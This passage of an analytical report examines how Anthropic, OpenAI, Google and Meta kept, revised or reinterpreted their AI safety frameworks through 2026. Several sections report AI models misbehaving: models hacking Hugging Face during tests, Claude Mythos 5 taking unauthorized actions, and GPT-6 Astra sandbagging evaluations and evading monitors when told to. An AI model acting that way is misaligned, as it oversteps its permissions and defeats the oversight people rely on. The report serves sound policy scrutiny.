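In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four ways it had fallen short of the text, including the late evaluations. The table lists each shortfall with the rule that replaced the old one.

| 2023 rule | What Anthropic did | Rule from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Finished one round three days late | Test after six months of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective computing power |
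| Test autonomy with listed placeholder tasks | Changed the tasks without updating the policy | Make a case that the model is far enough below the threshold, using whatever tests suit |
| Draw out the model's full abilities | Left out some basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing | Match the effort expected of real adversaries |
| Leave a sixfold margin for further scaling | In one area, ran tests not designed to establish the margin | Estimate informally how further scaling would affect results |

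The missing techniques probably mattered more than the three days, because poor testing can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. If the policy had promised only to test models regularly and carefully, nobody could have counted the shortfalls, though the public learned of them because Anthropic chose to report them.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. It loosened the timing and the margin, and removed the automatic consequence from its most precise threshold, which had been in place for 13 months. A score of 50 percent on the autonomy tasks would now lead Anthropic to do more testing and speed up its preparations, but would no longer trigger ASL-3 by itself. Anthropic had come to believe that those abilities didn't warrant ASL-3, and found that its most accurate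 tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Kaplow's account of rules and standards predicts this for a technology that changes quickly.

One of the looser rules in the new version was demanding in another way, because Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough from a threshold rather than rely, as before, on the model's failing a fixed test. If the evidence was unclear, the stricter safeguards applied.

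### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

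Anthropic credits the policy with this work, writing that it built increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who joined the company full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, gives a more detailed account. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to have them. Other teams then had to build them into products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very much like the policy.

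This is the best evidence that a safety framework has bound a company in the sense used here, because it identifies work the company would otherwise have neglected and explains how the text led to that work. The evidence comes from insiders with a reason to think well of the policy, but Karnofsky also doubts whether the result was worth all the effort, which someone merely advertising the policy would be unlikely to admit. A better reason for caution is that some rivals have since added similar classifiers. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have faced commercial or legal pressures that would eventually have moved Anthropic too. Anthropic also describes the burden on its operations as reasonable, so the episode can't show what it would have done if compliance had meant stopping.

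The security half of ASL-3 is less impressive. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic used a footnote to narrow the list of thieves it had to guard against, and called the revision minor. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change in the month the standard took effect, when an unmet requirement would have been most awkward.

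The change may also have settled a disagreement within the company. Karnofsky says some staff thought ASL-3 security meant that even skilled employees with authorized access couldn't steal the weights, while others thought it meant much less. Karnofsky considers the first goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably met the second even without its main new security measure, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. So after 20 months and three revisions, staff were still unsure what a framework known for its detail required of them. Under the narrower reading Anthropic chose, the security standard required little that the company wasn't already doing, though Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic build up its security staff and capacity faster.

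### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves several former commitments into the second group.

| | Contents of version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do |
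| | Required safeguards for levels beyond the next one |
| | The threshold for models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the duty to show that their risks were under control |
| Moved to industry recommendations | Security strong enough to stop most theft by states |
| Kept | The ASL-3 protections already in place, a named officer in charge of the policy, and a channel for staff to report violations |
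| Added | A Risk Report every three to six months, also covering some models in use only inside the company |
| | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated but non-binding goals |
| | Promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| | A promise to make a serious effort to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost about the same |

Anthropic dropped the threshold for automating entry-level research two weeks after conceding that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached it, which fits the break-even model. But the company had already published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 even though the threshold didn't require it to, so keeping the duty might not have added much to its burden.

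Anthropic conceded in the changelog that the remaining threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the February text, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April the company clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Only models above the threshold trigger the promises to delay and the automatic requirement for outside review.

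Anthropic has strengthened other parts of the policy. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic limited access to the fully unredacted reports, which had been open to all staff with regular clearance, to a group of at least 200 employees.

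### Did Anthropic need a new policy?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had done little to make rivals take similar care, and no company could build some of the later safeguards alone. The old policy already had an escape clause, which may have been able to handle some of these problems.

Anthropic had broadened the clause in October 2024. Under the new version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its reasoning was that lowering them would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

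That clause already covered reckless rivals. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The clause did not allow Anthropic to cross a threshold first. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic began with strong safeguards under the old policy and could weaken them if others did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

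If Anthropic couldn't build a safeguard, the clause would have helped only if a rival moved first. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations is RAND's next level down, so the report supports the argument less than it seems to. Karnofsky argues that the company could meet even this lower standard in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by doing something equally drastic. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of facing this choice within two years.

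If they were right, the old pledge would have severely constrained Anthropic, and the company removed it before that could happen. This revision fits the break-even model better than any other discussed so far. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and describes a long and laborious process, but it was much less of a burden than a pause that might have lasted years.

Ambiguous thresholds made it harder for Anthropic to persuade others, because the company could not tell governments that a model was definitely dangerous. Even a large laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The ambiguity had not prevented Anthropic from applying safeguards in May 2025.

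Karnofsky adds that the harsh consequences of crossing the next thresholds were distorting Anthropic's judgment. Everyone involved knew that declaring a model over the line could badly damage the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of it, though he saw no unreasonable decisions. This is direct testimony that self-administered thresholds create an incentive problem. Version 3.0 reduces the pressure but does not remove it, since crossing the remaining threshold can still require a delay or an outside review.

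Karnofsky gives two reasons against keeping the pledge and using its escape clause if the need arose: staff would have had to work under two incompatible plans, and rivals would have learned that companies drop such commitments once they become inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. But Anthropic can still make that argument in its Risk Reports. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report, and if Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also compare itself with competitors and describe its efforts to get regulation. These requirements preserve some of the difficulty of using the old escape clause.

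*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the pledge later, but argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to change course. He says the company benefited because critics left its staff alone. But he thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, so this part of the dispute is about whether the company should face consequences for having promised too much.

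The escape clause weakens this criticism more for people who relied on the later policy than for those who relied on the 2023 text. The 2023 exception was so narrow that readers had good grounds to rely on the policy. From October 2024 the exception was broad enough that a careful reader should have expected a weaker commitment. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise the policy, but that is a poor defense when employees were telling outsiders that the commitment was firm. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving that impression.

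Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the new version but came to see it more favorably. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. However, they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also identify easy commitments that Anthropic left out, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Anthropic could have made these without waiting for anyone, so rivals' conduct can't explain their absence.

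### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic meant the Roadmap to replace some of the pressure the old pledge had created. It hopes that publishing dated goals will make its departments cooperate on them. The table covers every goal in the Roadmap or its update log as of October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Fate | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside testers do | Met early | Due January 1, 2027 |
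| Launch ambitious security research projects | Met, then replaced | Anthropic began two projects by April and set goals for each |
| Write an internal report on data retention | Met | Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met, then replaced | Anthropic counted a policy framework it had published by July |
| Prototype a check that outputs come from the right model | Met | The prototype runs on live systems |
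| Prototype an extremely secure research environment | Redated, then "broadly" met | Moved from May 15 to September 30; lacks matching physical security |
| Uphold the constitution that describes how Claude should behave | Reworded, then retired | Anthropic tested its alignment arguments less than it had intended |
| Improve security across the board | Open, with additions | Due July 1, 2027 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | Open | Due January 1, 2027 |
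| Record and monitor all critical AI development | Open | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Propose how governments can support outside evaluators inside labs | New in October | Due December 15, 2026 |
| Propose policies on the pace of AI development | New in October | Due January 15, 2027 |

Anthropic has closed seven goals. It counts six as at least broadly met and one as retired, and it has recorded none as missed.

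That record is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic picked goals it considered ambitious but achievable, after asking the staff who would do the work whether they could meet them. A company that sets its own goals should miss few of them, just as the orchestras in Downs and colleagues' comparison make few mistakes when they choose their own music. Several goals required only a document. The newest one allows Anthropic to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so Anthropic could hardly fail to meet it except by missing the deadline.

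Anthropic also graded itself generously in places. It judged the secure environment goal broadly achieved although it had postponed the physical controls to do other work. It retired the constitution goal after doing less of one part than planned and stopping another, a regular check of training data that had found nothing new. A stricter grader might have marked both goals as partly missed.

However, outsiders know about these gaps because Anthropic listed them. The most specific goal produced the clearest result. Anthropic compared its automated system with human contestants on eight questions, each against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and tied it in the other, taking a day or two where the contests took weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and hasn't yet published the full details, but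 readers can see what it tested and what would have counted as failure, which gives them much more to check than the phrase "broadly achieved" does.

None of this shows that the goals changed what Anthropic did. In May 2026 the company postponed the secure environment by four and a half months so staff could work on broader security improvements. That may have been the safer choice, but it shows that the company was willing to move a deadline when priorities conflicted. Anthropic has promised to avoid lowering its goals merely because it can't meet them, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it has failed to meet a goal or changed its priorities. Williams and Freund warned that the company would be "grading its own homework". The planned annual review won't solve this, because it covers procedures, not results.

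After Anthropic retired the constitution goal, the Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment, one of its four areas. Six weeks later, the company announced that it had delayed training its next model, partly to improve alignment.

### The training delay of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the same essay that announced the pause in general releases. He wrote that the company had recently decided its next generation of models would need better security and alignment than the company had at the time. It therefore moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

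No clause in the published policy appears to have required this delay. The July 2026 version requires Anthropic to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards that Anthropic's own don't match. Both conditions concern models above the threshold for automated research. Amodei said leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely, and he did not cite rivals' safeguards as a reason for the delay. The Roadmap doesn't require a delay either, and its main security goal isn't due until six months after training is to resume.

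The 2023 pledge might have required something similar, since it committed Anthropic to pausing when its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. There is no public record of Anthropic pausing under that pledge, but the company has paused twice since dropping it. The first pause was in the summer, when it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its own incident, and that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development.

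These pressures explain the pauses better than the text of any framework does. Amodei's views had also changed. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of becoming convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough and that companies had to slow down. Anthropic evidently did not need a pledge to delay training, and it is unknown whether its earlier pledge would have been sufficient, because the company removed it before it was tested.

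Outsiders can't easily confirm that the November delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Anthropic hasn't published the original training schedule, which would help settle the question.

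Even if the six-week delay is real, it may be far too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks of AI very small will take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination.

Anthropic has also said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that such a wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They argue that the effect would be this small because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

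Slowing down can be a large sacrifice for a company even if it has little effect on the world. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in so close a race, and if he is right, Anthropic gave up something valuable without a written commitment that required it to. Without such a commitment, nobody can count on it to do so again. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. In the paragraph announcing the November delay, Amodei named a month for restarting but no measurable standard for security or alignment. Outsiders will therefore have trouble telling whether Anthropic has met the higher standard when it resumes training.

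## How frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fared when they applied

Anthropic removed its pause pledge before any model had tested it. OpenAI still had a similar clause in force in August 2026, when it found that a model called Astra might have crossed its highest threshold for hacking ability. The case is probably the best public test so far of whether a detailed framework will stop a leading company from developing a model. OpenAI applied the threshold strictly and slowed its work, but it didn't announce a complete halt, and it released the model 27 days later.

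### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat.

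A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

| Level in cybersecurity | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|
| High | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Security controls that meet the High standard, and protection against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use |
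| Critical | The same test, applied to a greater danger | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard |

The halt is a weaker commitment than it looks, because OpenAI hadn't yet written the Critical standard and the halt would end once OpenAI had *specified* the safeguards, which is easier than building them. A separate clause requires working safeguards during development, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are sufficient. A group of its leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, top leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

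*AI Lab Watch* raised this problem when the framework came out. Its post "OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework" called the new text clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards didn't state how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

### The competitor clause

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another part of OpenAI's framework, an escape clause that the company summarized as "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause is stricter. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that adjusting its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

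By Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning, the public acknowledgment should deter OpenAI from using this escape clause, though probably only slightly. But a less conspicuous passage also lets rivals' conduct affect OpenAI's decisions. When the internal group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. If it thought that rivals had already created most of the danger, it could accept weaker safeguards without using the escape clause or telling anyone.

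OpenAI didn't invoke the escape clause in its August and September announcements about Astra. The company had promised to acknowledge any use of the clause, so it probably didn't use it. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the group gave to baseline risk.

### Four weeks in the summer of 2026

Before OpenAI had any concerns about Astra's rating, other OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, and that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

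The breach and the rating prompted overlapping responses.

| When | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the breach | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet until it had secured them | The breach |
| August 7 | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's uses for risky actions | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
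| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold, while some work on Astra continued | Both |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | The new requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | |

OpenAI acted quickly on the rating. It reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of evaluations, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

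### Did OpenAI follow the halt clause?

The framework calls for a halt rather than a slowdown. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the clause took effect and what counts as specifying a standard.

If it took effect on August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, OpenAI could argue that it had already specified a standard, because it was using new security requirements to decide which work to pause. But in the announcement, OpenAI only listed types of protection, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights, without saying how well they had to work or presenting them as the missing Critical standard. If these requirements didn't count as that standard, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra.

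If the clause instead took effect on September 1, when OpenAI formally gave Astra the rating, it required no halt, because OpenAI announced the same day that its safeguards were sufficient. This reading would make the clause nearly useless, since a company could always finish its preparations before confirming the rating. Before a model is rated, the framework does require extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that it will reach Critical, but that requirement doesn't mention a halt.

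OpenAI didn't discuss the halt clause in any of its announcements before the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical rating as requiring "stronger safeguards during development and before release", which is accurate but omits the framework's most demanding requirement. OpenAI seems to have read the clause as banning only unsafe development. That is a sensible policy, and it may have been what the drafters intended, but a reader of the 2025 text would have expected something closer to a halt on all development.

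OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress, and when OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating two weeks later, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework. OpenAI hadn't promised the update, so this wasn't a breach, but the company had to apply its most important rule while the published text still lacked the key standard.

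There was also some doubt about who was applying the framework. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the rating added

The effects of the framework are hard to separate from those of the breach. OpenAI attributes its two-week training pause to the breach, so the pause can't be credited to the framework. Anthropic, which had already dropped its pause pledge, also paused training that summer.

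The monitoring rules are better evidence that the framework mattered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated systems that inspect a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. The systems page staff when they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI required this monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. After August 7 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, which it attributes to the possible Critical rating.

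OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also writes that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays", though much of that work resulted from the breach. As Anthropic did with its classifiers, OpenAI has identified a specific burden and explained how its framework led to it.

Still, OpenAI had just learned, a week late, that its models had hacked another company, so it had strong reasons to watch a more capable model closely even without a framework. The framework probably influenced which measures OpenAI took and how quickly, but no outsider can know whether the company would have slowed down less without the Critical clause.

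### Were the safeguards sufficient?

Before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the breach, using tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and warned other users that the new checks might interrupt legitimate tasks.

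OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Monitoring, one of the main safeguards for a Critical model, had therefore become less reliable for Astra, the model that needed it most. OpenAI notes that these failures occurred mostly when it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall.

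Reasonable people could disagree about whether this "sufficiently minimizes" the risk. The framework doesn't help settle the matter because it sets no level of assurance, a criticism *AI Lab Watch* had made 16 months earlier. The detailed threshold established that Astra was dangerous, but the decision to release it depended on this vague standard.

### Outside tests of the threshold

OpenAI could have defended a lower rating for Astra, so it doesn't seem to have stretched the evidence to keep the model below the Critical threshold. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it adds in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Since both routes to the Critical level involve hardened targets, OpenAI could have cited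 such results as a reason to stay at High. It relied instead on its own expert assessments, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

Later evidence supports OpenAI's choice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Earlier AISI networks contained a planted weakness, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this one as having no intentional way in. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

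| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, though they aren't conclusive because the network was only a simulation and AISI's setup contained a misconfiguration. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so, as it points out, the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. They support OpenAI's judgment that the condition in its if-then commitment had been met, but can't show whether OpenAI did enough in response. AISI published them on December 1, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

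OpenAI may have been willing to rate Astra Critical partly because the consequences were milder than those that, by Karnofsky's account, put pressure on Anthropic's judgments. OpenAI could still release the model two days later. If the rating had automatically stopped development for a year, OpenAI would have found it much harder to announce and might have found Irregular's results more persuasive.

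The halt clause probably required little more by November, when OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at launch. The clause applies only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for cybersecurity. Once the company decides it has done so, later models are subject only to the continuing requirement for sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, describes such safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

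OpenAI had also faced a dispute at the High level. In February, a watchdog alleged that it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, which OpenAI denies (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

### Google and the definition of a new model

At Google, the disputes have been about which releases require testing or reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a model card for it about three weeks later. Google said it considered the first release experimental. Critics replied that the company should still have documented the model's safety, because the public could already use it. In August 2025, sixty UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them.

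Google's delay was easy to see, but it was hard to call a breach. Unlike xAI, Google had no deadline to miss, because the White House commitments called for public reports on significant new models without saying when they were due. The delay meant that outsiders couldn't examine the company's safety evidence in the weeks when people first used the model.

A similar question arose on February 12, 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

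The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had also conducted further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, before Google announced that model.

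That inference is plausible, but it comes from a critic of the company, and the score alone doesn't prove it, because a mode designed for harder thinking could do much better than the ordinary version of the same model. The clause as quoted requires Google to conduct evaluations but not to publish them, and Google says it conducted some. Outsiders can't check when it ran them, what they covered, or whether it would have run them without the clause.

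Google's first answer is more revealing than the dispute about the underlying model, because it didn't address the test in the clause. The clause depends on how much performance improves, and the score had more than doubled. Google answered instead by citing which model the mode ran on, a test only Google could apply. A fairly specific trigger gave outsiders grounds to ask a pointed question, but Google still had room to answer it using a different test.

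### Meta's rules for the leader

Meta's framework was unlikely to apply to many of its models. Zhu found that Meta narrowed the framework in March 2025, so that a model that only caught up with its rivals no longer qualified. Meta's promise to stop development covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A company that trails its competitors could follow both rules without changing any of its decisions.

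A reasonable argument for this design is that holding back a model may prevent little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the argument assumes that the first model's safeguards are no better than the second's, and it gives only the leading company a reason to be careful. OpenAI's competitor clause rests on similar reasoning, but it also requires OpenAI to confirm the rival's conduct, acknowledge the change and remain safer than the rival, which this design does not.

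It's unclear whether Meta's April 2026 switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" allowed it to release anything it would otherwise have withheld, since Meta itself judged the risk under both rules. To find out, the public would need Meta's assessment of the same model under each rule.

### Interpretation as an alternative to revision

The cases at the three companies differ mainly in how they limited the effect of a clause.

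| Clause | What the company did | What outsiders can't know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards during development for Critical models | Paused some work and extended monitoring | Whether the breach alone would have led to the same measures |
| OpenAI: halt until it has specified a Critical standard | Paused only the work that didn't meet its new requirements | When it considered the standard specified |
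| OpenAI: adjust safeguards if a rival is careless | Announced no use of the clause | Whether rivals' models influenced its view of acceptable risk |
| Google: evaluate materially improved models | First relied on older evaluations, then reported new ones | What the new evaluations covered, and when it ran them |
| Meta: don't release high-risk models | Replaced the rule with "Deploy with mitigations" | Whether the old rule would have stopped any release |

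Only OpenAI's safeguards clause was followed by burdensome action that the company publicly attributed to its framework. The clause had some advantages over the others. OpenAI had defined the trigger in advance, announced that a model might have met it, and could carry out the required response in weeks without giving up the model. None of these cases shows a company abandoning a valuable model, or delaying one for many months, because of its framework.

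OpenAI left its halt clause in place and announced that a model might have triggered it. The break-even model would have predicted that OpenAI would rewrite the clause shortly before it became expensive, as Anthropic did with its own promise. But OpenAI may not have needed to, because it could interpret "halt" as a partial pause and decide for itself when it had specified the missing standard. This probably attracted less criticism than deleting the clause would have.

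OpenAI could have made this kind of interpretation much harder by publishing the Critical standard in April 2025, when it had no model near the threshold. Outsiders could then have compared Astra's safeguards with a list written before the company knew how much a delay would cost. Kaplow's argument about rules may explain why it didn't, since a standard written 16 months early might have been badly out of date by the time it applied. A compromise would require OpenAI to publish the standard before resuming work on a model that might be Critical, and to have someone outside the company confirm that the safeguards meet it.

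## Short promises under pressure

Companies can reinterpret, delete or ignore a one-sentence promise as easily as a clause in a long framework. The four promises below range from a vague pledge to step aside for a safer rival to a ban on two uses of a product. Four well-known cases can't show how often short promises hold, but they show some ways such promises survive or fail.

### Google's ban on weapons and surveillance

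Google's 2018 principles listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate principles of international law (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). The surveillance ban covered only technologies that violate international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, and Google decided for itself what those norms were.

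There are few public examples of Google turning down work because of this list. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) notes that the company did not renew its Project Maven contract. But Google made that decision days before it published the principles, so the staff protest probably explains both. A better example is JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which Google declined to bid for in October 2018. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

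The pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, so keeping it meant leaving some work to competitors. Google kept the list for more than six and a half years, then removed it on February 4, 2025. In its place, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). This language describes how Google will do whatever work it accepts, instead of ruling out certain work as the list did. When Love, Solon and Alba (2025) asked about the change for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, a spokesperson sent them a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development".

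Reporters noticed the deletion the same day. A list of four items is hard to remove discreetly, whereas Zhu found that companies often leave changes to long frameworks out of their changelogs. But publicity was the only obstacle, since Google could edit its own web page without anyone's permission. Some employees still objected, and AlterNet quoted one critic on a "long-standing employee sentiment" at Google against being in the business of war. That sentiment had helped end a contract in 2018 but did not stop Google from deleting the pledge in 2025.

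### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

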